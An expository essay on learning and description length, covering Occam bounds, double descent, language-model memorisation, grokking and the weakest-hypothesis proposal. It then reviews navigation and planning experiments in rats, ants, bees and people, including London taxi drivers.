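Suppose a driver has noted the correct turn to the station at each of 1,000 junctions. Each turn takes 2 bits, so memorising them all takes 2,000 bits. The driver then finds a 200-bit rule that gives the correct turn at 950 of the junctions. Each of the 50 exceptions takes about 12 bits, 10 to name the junction and 2 for the turn. The rule and its exceptions take 200 + 50 × 12 = 800 bits, 40% of the length of the list.

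The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule does not determine. *Hodology* (2020) points out that the rule's length is fixed, while the saving from using it grows with the amount of data. With only 100 junctions and five exceptions, the list would take 200 bits and the rule with its exceptions about 245, so the rule would not yet shorten the description.

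The principle can also lead to a false rule if the data happen to be misleading. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a fair coin that lands the same way up on every toss. The shortest description is then that it always will, although someone with good reason to expect a fair coin would disagree. This is rare, since 20 tosses of a fair coin all come up heads about once in a million attempts.

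A short description of past turns need not work at the next junction. The *Occam bound* limits how much worse it can do there. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a general version. For a model that takes *L* bits to describe and *N* independent training examples, it becomes

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N*),

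which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts with a single model chosen before seeing any data. The chance that its training error is too low by more than *g* is at most *e*^(−2*Ng*²). A learner that searches through many models is more likely to find one whose training error is low by luck. There are 2^*L* descriptions of *L* bits, so the chance that at least one of these models has a training error too low by more than *g* is at most 2^*L* × *e*^(−2*Ng*²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *g* gives the square root.

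With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the gap is at most about 0.06 for a model of 100 bits and 0.19 for one of 1,000 bits. The driver has only 1,000 examples, so the guarantees would be weaker even if the junctions were a random sample.

| What the driver uses | Length | Error at the observed junctions | Highest error guaranteed at new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 200 bits | 5% | 32% |
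| Rule and exceptions | 800 bits | 0% | 53% |
| Full list | 2,000 bits | 0% | 83% |

Picking one of four turns at random is wrong 75 per cent of the time, so the guarantee for the full list is worthless. Storing exceptions also weakens the guarantee because they help only at junctions the driver has already seen.

The proof depends on how many models the learner considers, and it would work equally well for a list of 2^100 very complicated ones fixed in advance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, conclude that such results do not show that simple hypotheses are more credible. They see the advantage of simplicity as practical, because a learner that knows nothing about its target can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until one fits, whereas an arbitrary list may contain none that fit. They also note that no learning method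 beats guessing when averaged over all conceivable targets. A preference for short rules therefore helps only in a world whose regularities can be described briefly in the learner's language.

### Double descent

Large neural networks seem to contradict this reasoning. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned every label, which shows that they could memorise the whole training set. Yet the same kind of network, trained with the true labels, classified new photographs well. As many networks gain parameters, their error on new data falls, rises as they begin to overfit, and then falls a second time. Textbooks had described only the first fall and the rise.

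Belkin and colleagues made this *double descent* widely known in 2019. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and shows that it also occurs in very simple models, although many researchers took it for a peculiarity of modern neural networks. An invented example with up to four parameters shows how it can happen. Four apps estimate how many minutes a taxi trip will take, and a program combines their estimates by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The program learns the weights from the first two trips.

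| Trip | App A | App B | App C | App D | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Third (new) | 30 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

| Apps used | Weights learned | Prediction for the third trip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 29.4 | 1.6 |
| A and B | −1.11, 2.22 | 37.8 | 6.8 |
| All four | 0.25, 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

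With one app, no weight fits both training trips exactly, so the program uses the closest fit. With two apps, only one pair of weights fits both trips, and it greatly magnifies the apps' small errors. With four apps, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The program uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the weight over all the apps, so their errors partly cancel.

The model with four weights is also easier to describe. Weights of exactly one quarter also fit both training trips, so "take the average" almost fully describes it. But rounding the two-app weights to −1 and 2 gives 9 and 18 minutes for the trips that took 10 and 20.

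*Effective dimensionality* is a rough count of the parameters that the data determine. For each independent direction of change in the parameters, let λ measure how sharply the training error rises. The effective dimensionality is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where α is a constant. If α is 1 and three directions have λ equal to 100, 10 and 0.1, they count as 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about 2. In the image network and the linear model that Wilson discusses, this number rises with model size until the model can fit its training data exactly. As the model grows further, both this number and the error on new data fall.

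Wilson concludes that a learner should be able to represent complicated models but prefer simple ones. For example, a polynomial with powers up to 15 can fit almost anything. When Wilson penalised higher powers more heavily, this polynomial did at least as well as both an unpenalised version and a simple quadratic, on small and large data sets alike. Large networks seem to favour simple solutions even without a deliberate penalty. Wilson suggests that as a network gains parameters, the settings that fit the data smoothly vastly outnumber those that memorise it. In support, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks performed comparably to ones trained in the ordinary way. Why larger networks tend toward simpler solutions remains an open question.

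Researchers also disagree about which older theory explains double descent. Wilson says that *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a type of model can fit under every possible yes-or-no labelling, cannot explain it because it penalises the mere ability to memorise. Lee and Cherkassky argue in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022) that bounds based on VC dimension explain it fully and that deep-learning researchers have misread them. Both sides agree that double descent needs no new theory and that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to count.

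### How many bits a network contains

The Occam bound applies to a neural network if *L* is the length of its compressed file. A network that has learned a regularity can compress to a very small file, but one that has memorised random labels does not compress much, so its bound is too loose to be useful. Wilson reports a bound of this type for a network with millions of parameters: with 95 per cent confidence, it misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of new images in a standard ten-category test. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gives bounds that show a double descent, in which the guaranteed error rose and then fell again as the network became wider, much like the measured error.

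*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It used versions trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the best balance between model size and training data for a given amount of computing. If each parameter takes 3 bits after rounding, such a model contains only 0.15 bits per training token, whatever its size.

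Guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, and a typical trained model has a loss of about 3. With typical values, a rounded version of the model is guaranteed a loss at most about 2.6 bits higher than the trained model's, on average. This guarantee is loose but far better than guessing. It improves as models grow, partly because rounding harms larger models less. However, it covers only a newly sampled next token after a passage from the training text, so it does not apply to unfamiliar documents.

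Finzi and colleagues also estimated a model's information content without counting parameters. They considered a hypothetical sender and receiver with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model, and both models then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and a trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text using the trained model, is an upper limit on the information that the model has taken in.

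This limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, had taken in only about twice as much by this measure. For all the models tested, counting 4 bits per parameter gave a smaller limit. The two limits should cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters, so the claim that very large models contain less than 4 bits per parameter relies on extrapolation.

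*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity directly by training small language models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits, or 11 bits per token. As the number of sequences grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

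On average the networks stored 3.5 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this only to 3.8, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the 19,800-bit map of the large town would fit into fewer than 5,700 parameters. Both storage figures are lower limits, because better training might store more in each parameter.

Morris and colleagues then used real text, which has patterns. Their networks memorised small collections of passages. Once a collection exceeded a network's capacity, the network stored less about individual passages and did better on new text. Error on new text was highest when the amount of data was close to the capacity. A simple interpretation of this double descent is that once a network can no longer store every example separately, it has to store what the examples share.

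This cannot be the only reason networks generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks to divide whole numbers on a clock with a prime number of hours. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because twice 5 is 10, which is three hours past a full turn. A 113-hour clock has 12,656 possible divisions, and memorising the answers to half of them takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured that their networks could store 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising those answers would take about 55,000 parameters.

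Some networks with more than enough room to memorise these answers still learned to answer new questions without delay. Larger networks memorised the training answers first and only later began to answer new questions correctly, a delay known as *grokking*. Song and Ye explain the difference by speed. They measured how long networks took to memorise random answers and found that the number of passes through the data was about

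12 × *e*^(11.1*f*),

where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers fill. If the answers fill half the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 passes, and if they fill a tenth, about 37. In a small network, finding the rule is faster than memorising, so the network generalises at once. In a large network, memorising is faster.

The size at which the two speeds cross rises and falls with the size at which grokking begins, though the two sizes differ. Formulas fitted to smaller clocks also predicted that no network would consistently memorise first on clocks of more than about 168 hours. This held at 197 and 199 hours, where no network size that Song and Ye tried showed the delay in all ten runs. The result comes from a single type of puzzle, but it is good evidence that spare capacity does not by itself make a network memorise. The networks' capacity per parameter was also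 less than a quarter of what Morris and colleagues found, so the number of bits a parameter can store is not fixed.

All this evidence concerns the possessed model, and it favours description length over parameter count as a measure of size. A network with billions of parameters may contain a fairly short model, just as the four-app program contains little more than an average. The length of the compressed network is only an upper limit on the length of the required model. The guarantees assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. An agent that must generalise to new goals may need facts that no earlier task required.

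### The least restrictive hypothesis

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that description length, too, is the wrong measure. Among the hypotheses that give exactly the right answers in the known cases, Bennett proposes choosing the one that rules out the least. A hypothesis's *weakness* is the number of possible situations and outcomes it allows. A short statement can be very restrictive, as in Bennett's example "all things are blue crabs", and a long one can assert almost nothing.

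For example, suppose every road closure a driver has seen was on the north bank and on Mill Road. "Closures are on the north bank" is weaker than "closures are on Mill Road" because it allows closures in more places. The two statements are about equally long, so length gives the driver little reason to prefer either.

Bennett tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which gives 16 correct strings for each operation. A program received some of these strings and formed two logical rules that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. It then used each rule to fill in a missing bit in each of the 16 strings. The table gives the share of trials in which each rule reproduced all 16 correct strings and no wrong ones.

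| Strings seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better than the shortest rule in every case, and clearly better with 14 strings. Bennett gives its success rate as 1.1 to 5 times that of the shortest rule, but the fivefold figure compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) reports the same result as an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent, although a rate 1.1 times as high is an improvement of only 10 per cent. The experiment shows that the shortest rule is not always the best choice, but it covers only two operations on very short strings and measures length in one logical language.

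Bennett also offers a proof that weakness is the best possible criterion if all tasks are equally likely. This is hard to reconcile with the result that no learning method beats guessing on average over all targets. The proof seems to miscount the tasks that a hypothesis gets right. Suppose a new junction has a left and a right turn, and the correct turns may be left only, right only, both or neither. A hypothesis that allows both turns includes all the correct ones in each of the four cases, while a hypothesis that allows only left does so in two. The proof counts these cases as successes. But Bennett defines a hypothesis as correct only if it allows exactly the correct turns, and each hypothesis does that in one case out of four.

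The 2024 paper defends equal likelihood by arguing that the environment itself favours no goal. It also explains why short hypotheses so often generalise well. The length of a statement depends on the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had a word for every possible fact, every statement would be one word long, and length would carry no information. Real vocabularies are limited, and Bennett argues that evolution and other processes that favour versatility give short forms to the most widely useful statements. Short hypotheses then generalise well because they tend to be weak. This explanation is plausible for human language and does not depend on the disputed proof.

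Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to "Is Complexity an Illusion?"*, found a more basic difficulty with Bennett's theory, using a task in which a red box must be labelled "red" and a blue box "blue". In the theory, a policy is a set of facts that must all hold, so a policy that contains the label "red" rules out the correct answer for the blue box. A policy with neither label allows wrong answers. Simmons checked all 16 policies in a small version of the task and found that none was correct. Simmons suggests one possible repair, which is to let a policy consist of several statements, one for each label. Until the theory can express policies of this kind, it is a poor guide to agents that must act differently in different states.

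Finding the weakest hypothesis also takes a lot of computation. Bennett (2022) acknowledges in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that the number of statements to search can double with each fact added to the vocabulary. With 100 facts, it can reach about 10^30.

### A world larger than the agent

So far the learner has had a fixed set of examples and enough capacity for a model that suits them. In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the *big-world hypothesis*, which says that agents generally lack this capacity because the environment is too large for them to model fully. An agent may therefore be unable to store the best fixed solution and should instead keep revising an approximate one, which researchers call *tracking*.

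Tracking can help even if the environment never changes. Suppose an agent has room for only half the 19,800-bit map of the large town, and its passengers alternate between traveling within the western half for a month and within the eastern half for a month. If the agent learns one half and then stops learning, it has the right map only half the time. If it replaces its map at the start of each month, it has the right map almost always, although it has to relearn the same streets every time.

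Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the agent's problem as choosing what information to take in, keep and discard. Researchers study this problem in *continual learning*, where training never ends. Some imitate a big world by limiting the agent, for example by capping how much information it can hold. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that such artificial limits may not capture the big world hypothesis well. It proposes making the agent part of the environment it models, so that the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent.

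But the argument that an agent must keep learning (tracking) depends on the required model being too large for the agent. That is true of only some tasks, even in a large world. If a town with no road closures gained a million junctions, the row-and-column rule for driving in it would grow by only a few bits.

Experiments on continual learning have not yet settled how common such tasks are. Kumar and colleagues argue that the artificial environments in use change in unnatural ways and do not properly represent a small agent in a much bigger world. An agent that does better by continuing to learn in such an environment may only be keeping up with changes the designers built in. A better test would keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's capacity, to see whether the advantage of continued learning disappears once the agent has enough capacity for the required model.

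## Experiments on navigation and planning in animals and people

Researchers who study animals and people mostly infer the subject's model from its behaviour, because they can't vary a rat's memory the way an engineer varies the size of a network, or look up how many streets a taxi driver knows. They let a subject learn a place, then block a route or move the subject somewhere else, and see whether it copes better than it could by repeating a practised list of turns. Sizes in this section are rough counts of what an animal or person has to store about its surroundings, in bits or in separate quantities.

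### Rats that learned without food

In the 1920s, most American psychologists explained maze learning as habit. They thought food at the end strengthened the turns that had led to it, much as in model-free reinforcement learning. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats also learned where each turn led. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik tested three groups of hungry rats in a maze of 14 junctions, each with one way forward and one dead end. Every rat ran the maze once a day.

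The first group of rats found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. The second group never found food and improved only a little. The third found food from the eleventh day on. Until then it had done about as badly as the second group, but on the twelfth day it made about as few errors as the first. These rats had evidently learned the maze during the days without food and used what they knew once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

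The result is strong evidence that rats learn more than rewarded turns, but much weaker evidence that they learn a map. A rat that remembers which side is the dead end at each junction needs only 14 bits, and it can use them without knowing where anything is.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman's best-known evidence for a cognitive map is a shortcut experiment from 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the experiment and its replications. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a table and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a box of food. A lamp behind the food gave the only light. The experimenters then removed the box, blocked the runway and fitted 18 new paths to the table, like the rays of a sun. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) took it. Only 12 of the paths counted, so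 chance would give 8 per cent.

Tolman concluded that the rats had a "wider comprehensive map" of the room and not just a record of one route. He called this a *cognitive map*, and his 1948 article on the idea became one of the most cited in psychology.

Later experimenters mostly failed to find the shortcut effect. Duvelle and Grieves sorted 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, by the path that subjects preferred.

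| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked route | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Another path with nothing special about it | 13% |
| One of the outermost paths | 6% |
| Towards or away from a light or similar cue | 6% |

None of the six studies from the next 20 years found a preference for the shortcut, although two copied the apparatus and training closely. Some later successes are weak. One involved only four blind rats, and people in virtual mazes largely followed the light. Later accounts have also exaggerated the original result. For example, *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018), which reports one of the failures with people, describes Tolman's rats as having "overwhelmingly" chosen the shortcut, though almost two thirds of them did not.

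A rat could find the shortcut without a map by heading for the lamp, but when later experimenters moved the lamp, their rats did not follow it. A rat could also keep track of its own turns and distances. Such estimates are imprecise and should have sent many rats down the paths beside path 6, but Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance would predict. The scoring may also have contributed to the result. Six paths on the side away from the food had to be shorter to fit in the room, and if a rat chose one of these, the experimenters counted its second choice instead. Duvelle and Grieves find no explanation that fits all the facts and treat the original result as an outlier.

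Failing this test does not show that an animal lacks a map. In the virtual version, the group that most often took the shortcut was no more accurate than the others at pointing to the goal, and people drew fairly accurate plans whichever path they had chosen. In another replication, Muir and Taube recorded head-direction cells, neurons that fire when a rat faces a particular way. Four rats chose the shortcut in only one of 16 tests, even though their sense of direction was intact. The directions their cells responded to had shifted by less than 1 degree on average since training. A rat in a strange maze may prefer to explore, or to get back to the route it knows.

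### Two numbers that lead an ant home

Biologists call keeping track of one's own turns and distances *path integration*. Desert ants are the classic example. They wind across hot, nearly featureless sand in search of dead insects, sometimes for more than 100 metres, and then run straight back to the nest. An ant can do this with two running totals. After each stretch of length *d* in compass direction θ, measured from east,

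*x* → *x* + *d* cos θ and *y* → *y* + *d* sin θ.

The nest is then √(*x*² + *y*²) away, in the direction opposite to (*x*, *y*). An ant that ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest is 50 metres from home, whatever route it took.

The ant gets its direction from the sky and its distance from its steps. In 2006, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts started searching for the nest after about 15 metres and the ants on stumps after less than 6. Both groups had taken about as many steps as on the way out, but the length of their steps had changed.

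Recording a position to within 10 centimetres in an area 200 metres square takes 11 bits for each total, or 22 bits in all, however long and winding the journey. This is close to the smallest memory that could do the job, and it contains nothing about the terrain. It also leaves the ant unable to notice certain mistakes. If an experimenter picks up an ant at the feeder and puts it down elsewhere, it runs the usual distance in the usual direction, misses the nest and then searches in widening loops. (Ants also learn landmarks, which help them where there are any.)

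Path integration allows some shortcuts. If an animal remembers that one feeder is 300 metres north of its nest and another is 400 metres east, it can subtract one position from the other and fly the 500 metres straight between the feeders, even if it has never travelled that route. Taking a new route between two known places therefore does not prove that an animal has a map of the land in between.

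### Honeybees in the wrong place

A bee carried to a new place in a dark box cannot work out its position by path integration. If it flies straight home, it must have recognised something at the new place. Displacement is therefore a better test than the shortcut, though biologists have argued for 40 years about what the bees recognise.

In 1986, James Gould reported that honeybees took novel shortcuts between two feeding sites. According to Duvelle and Grieves, later teams could repeat this only if prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. The dispute revived when radar let researchers follow single bees over whole landscapes. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) describes the usual design. Bees learn to fly between the hive and a feeder several hundred metres away. The experimenters catch a bee as it leaves the feeder, release it elsewhere in the area it has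 explored, and track it. It first flies the direction and distance that would have brought it home from the feeder, as a displaced ant does. It then searches, and finally flies straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it can see neither when it sets off.

Supporters take the last stage as evidence of a map. *Navigation outside of the box* (2014) treats the radar studies as settling the question in favour of map-like behaviour. It adds that, at some distances and angles, bees take shortcuts between feeders they know and places they have learned about only from another bee's dance. But a bee could take those shortcuts by subtracting one remembered vector from another. Sceptics explain the displaced bees' flights home by familiar routes, landmarks or views. Each remembered view might trigger a flight in a certain direction.

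A further experiment tested one form of this explanation, in which each landmark triggers a flight in a fixed direction relative to the sun. Bees steer by the sun and use an internal clock to allow for its movement, which averages 15 degrees an hour. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) reports that anaesthetising bees for six hours slowed or stopped this clock. When released, the bees first flew too far to the east, as expected if they misjudged the sun. If the explanation were right, their final flight home should have gone wrong too, but it was as good as that of untreated bees.

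This is good evidence that the bees used the landscape to correct their course. The skyline varied by no more than 2 degrees in height, so they probably used features on the ground. But the result is consistent with either a map or a set of views, because a bee that steers by how the ground looks, without using the sun, would also get home even if its clock ran slow. To tell which the bees use, experimenters would have to find places that a bee can relate to the hive only by combining what it learned on different flights.

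*The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation* (2019) contrasts separate memories of routes with a general memory that relates places to one another. These two explanations differ in how much an animal must store as the number of places grows. Ten places form 45 pairs, so an animal that stores a distance and direction for every pair needs 90 numbers. An animal that stores two coordinates for each place needs only 20 and can calculate the distances and directions. A bee with only three or four important places would gain little from storing coordinates instead.

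In other animals, the transition can be gradual. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024) counts a representation as a map only if it places several locations in one coordinate system, but allows for intermediate cases in which an animal stores several vectors between fixed points. When researchers displace migrating birds, those on their first journey keep to the same compass direction, while experienced birds change course toward their usual destination.

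### A maze with wormholes

People's descriptions of what they know are not always reliable either. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, tested whether people store places on a consistent flat map by giving them a layout that no such map can represent. In a simple version, A is 5 metres west of home, B is 5 metres east, and a 2-metre passage joins them. A flat map that gets the distances from home right puts A and B 10 metres apart, so any flat map gets at least one of the distances wrong.

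Participants wore a headset and walked through a virtual hedge maze with eight objects in it. For some, the maze contained two wormholes, invisible points in the corridors where the program moved them 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the maze by 90 degrees. The view matched on both sides, so they saw no change. Everyone also practised walking from a home position to each object by a path without wormholes, which gave them the information needed to form an ordinary map.

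| | Ordinary maze | Maze with wormholes |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Use of the wormhole route, or the matching route | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route walked | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| Average error in direct shortcuts, towards the wormhole | 4° | 37° |

For the last test, the hedges disappeared and people had to walk straight to where they remembered an object. If they relied on the wormhole route, their error should have been 45 degrees, and it was 37 degrees in the first experiment and 42 in the second. The same person who had walked correctly from home to the cactus headed for a spot 6 metres from it when starting at the bookcase. In the second experiment, two thirds of the estimates put neighbouring objects in the wrong order. Across both experiments, one person out of 50 noticed anything odd.

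Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *labelled graph*, a network of places and the paths between them, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each turn. These labels need not be consistent with one another. To take a shortcut, a person adds up the lengths and turns along a known route, performing path integration in the imagination. An earlier experiment in an ordinary maze, reported in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), supports both parts of this idea. People's most frequent routes and detours were ones they had not travelled while learning, so they had not merely memorised routes. When routes had the same number of links, people usually took the shortest in metres, so they also knew something about distance.

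### What a labelled graph saves

Whether a labelled graph saves storage depends on the alternative. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, reduced the wormhole maze to about 40 corners. A floor plan that records hedge or path for every 10-centimetre square of the 11-metre maze would take 12,100 bits. A table of the distance and direction between every two corners would need 1,560 numbers. The labelled graph needs about 160. At 4 bits each, which is enough for 16 different lengths or directions, that is 640 bits, and people's shortcuts vary so much that finer labels would be wasted. But a flat map that stores two coordinates for each corner needs only about 80 numbers. (Both also need a list of which corners are joined.)

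The graph is far smaller than a picture of the maze but larger than a list of positions on a flat map. It is easier to update than the list, because when a path turns out to be longer than expected, only one label changes. On the flat map, however, distances must be consistent with one another, so a better measurement of one path also improves the estimates for its neighbours.

Baumann and Mallot also challenge the conclusion that people do without a flat map. They used a program to find the flat layout that best fit all the local lengths and turns. The resulting map was badly distorted, and some of its corridors crossed. They then used it to predict people's shortcuts. In the first data set, the average error was 15 degrees for the distorted map and 12 for the labelled graph. In the second, it was 2 degrees for the map and 6 for the graph. Neither difference was significant. A standard score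 that penalises a model for each adjustable quantity strongly favoured the flat map, which had 82 such quantities while the graph had 162, counting those that describe random variation.

The equal fit is convincing evidence that Warren and colleagues ruled out only an accurate flat map. The score is weaker evidence that people use a flat map. The program calculated the flat map from lengths and angles taken from the maze, and neither set of numbers was fitted to people's behaviour, so the penalty shows only that the flat map is more compact. The program also found two flat maps, and Baumann and Mallot report the one that matched the participants better.

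Experiments in other impossible environments have given mixed results. *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge* (Ericson and Warren, 2020) tested four hypotheses in three virtual mazes and favoured the graph. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people could usually find the shortest route through impossible mazes, but relied more on turns that had led to a target before, which is closer to using a table of turns than to using either kind of map.

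The newest experiment suggests that people form a flat map. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) had 64 people walk between two virtual rooms. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by a metre, so that together they were longer than the space that contained them, but nobody noticed. When these people later arranged the objects on a screen, their maps matched an ordinary layout without the overlap better than the one they had experienced. They had made the oblong rooms nearly square so that both would fit. When they imagined standing at one object and pointed to another, their average error was 45 degrees, compared with 17 for people who had seen ordinary rooms.

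Yet inside the virtual rooms, the same people walked to the remembered positions of hidden objects as accurately as the others, to within about 34 centimetres. Their memory, or the view of each room, gave them more accurate information than the map they drew. McAvan and McNamara suggest that people hold consistent local maps within an inconsistent larger one. *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment* (2024), an experiment on a virtual sphere, also concludes that people combine several flat local maps. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Local maps would let a person use compact coordinates within each room or district and store only a few rough links between them.

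### What it costs to learn London

London taxi drivers are the best-studied people who have memorised a very large map. To get a licence, a candidate must learn about 25,000 streets around Charing Cross and thousands of landmarks, and must recite a short route between any two points. This takes three to four years, and many candidates never qualify. If each street meets four others, a plain list of which streets meet takes only about 750,000 bits, less than 100 kilobytes. A candidate who studied 35 hours a week for three and a half years would learn that list at about two bits a minute.

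In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues used brain scans to compare the hippocampus in 16 London taxi drivers and 50 other men. The hippocampus contains neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Its rear part was larger in the drivers and its front part smaller, and the rear was larger in those who had driven for longer. A similar difference appeared in a later comparison with London bus drivers, who also drive all day but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers were also worse at some new learning, such as redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

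These comparisons could not show whether learning the streets had changed the drivers' brains or whether people with such brains were more likely to become drivers. Woollett and Maguire answered much of this question in 2011 by following 79 trainees and 31 other men from the start of training. At first the groups did not differ in the hippocampus or in memory. Three to four years later, the rear hippocampus had grown in the 39 trainees who qualified, but not in the 20 unsuccessful trainees who came back for a second scan or in the comparison group. Those who qualified also did worse at recalling the complicated figure.

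This is strong evidence that learning a large map changes the brain, and it suggests that the map takes up capacity that other learning could use. It does not measure how much capacity each street takes up. The successful trainees had studied about twice as many hours a week, so the growth may be due as much to practice as to the amount they stored.

Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) asked taxi drivers to call out routes street by street. The drivers appeared to settle the most complicated parts of a journey early, before they reached them in the sequence, so they do not seem to search the whole map when they plan.

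### Planning with part of a maze

Even in a maze that they can see in full, people may plan with a simplified version. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, work out which version would be best. Their planner includes only some of the obstacles in its model, finds the best plan in that model, and then carries out the plan in the real maze. They score each choice of obstacles *c* as

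value(*c*) = *U*(plan made with *c*) − |*c*|,

where *U* is how well the plan works in reality and |*c*| is the number of obstacles included, a simple measure of the model's description length.

Suppose a driver could take three closures into account. Closure 1 is on the direct road. Closure 2 is on the most obvious detour. Closure 3 is on a side street right next to the road that turns out to be best. The driver's score is the number of minutes spent driving plus the number of closures in the model, and lower scores are better.

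| Closures in the model | Minutes actually driven | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 15 |

The best model contains closures 1 and 2, although the driver will never go near closure 2. It leaves out closure 3, which the driver will pass. Like a value-equivalent model, it includes only what affects the choice of plan.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the theory would probably include and those it would probably leave out, and again into those with high and low awareness. The two divisions correlated at about 0.5, so the theory predicted attention fairly well but far from perfectly.

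A stricter experiment with 78 people used mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best path, like closure 2. The obstacles disappeared before anyone moved. Afterwards, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. Their memory was better for the obstacles that the theory included. A combined model used the theory's prediction and ten rival predictors based on such things as ordinary search and visual prominence. Removing the theory's prediction worsened the fit more than removing any one of the rivals.

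Ho and colleagues conclude that people balance usefulness and complexity optimally, but they leave open how people could do this. Seven obstacles allow 128 models, and testing a plan from each against the real maze is more work than solving the maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people add objects to the model as the need arises while they plan.

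It compared the two theories on experiments by Ho's team in which obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time theory's predictions of which obstacles people would look at correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory. These results favour the view that people build an adequate model while planning, rather than picking the ideal model in advance. In both theories, people's models are much smaller than the maze.

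### From behaviour to the model inside

Behaviour can set a lower limit on how much information an animal has stored. If an ant at the same patch of sand heads for home in any of 16 directions, depending on how it got there, it must carry at least 4 bits of information about its journey. The memory proofs for robots use the same argument, which works only if the ant could not have worked out the direction from anything in view.

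Failure does not set an upper limit in the same way. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of perception, argues that researchers can infer that people lack a complex representation only if the task required one. In a simpler task, people may never take in the extra detail, or may forget it. Someone who forgets an obstacle in one of Ho's mazes might have remembered it if it had mattered.

Some researchers infer a person's model from their behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on Ho and colleagues' theory to estimate what a person has left out of their model. Someone who walks straight across a patch of ice, for example, may have planned as if it were not there. The estimate relies on an assumption about how people plan, because someone who knew about the ice but misjudged the risk could take the same path. Lu and colleagues proved much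 the same for artificial agents that perform poorly.

Behaviour is weakest as evidence about the form in which people and animals store information. The labelled graph and the distorted flat map predict people's shortcuts equally well, although one is twice as large as the other.

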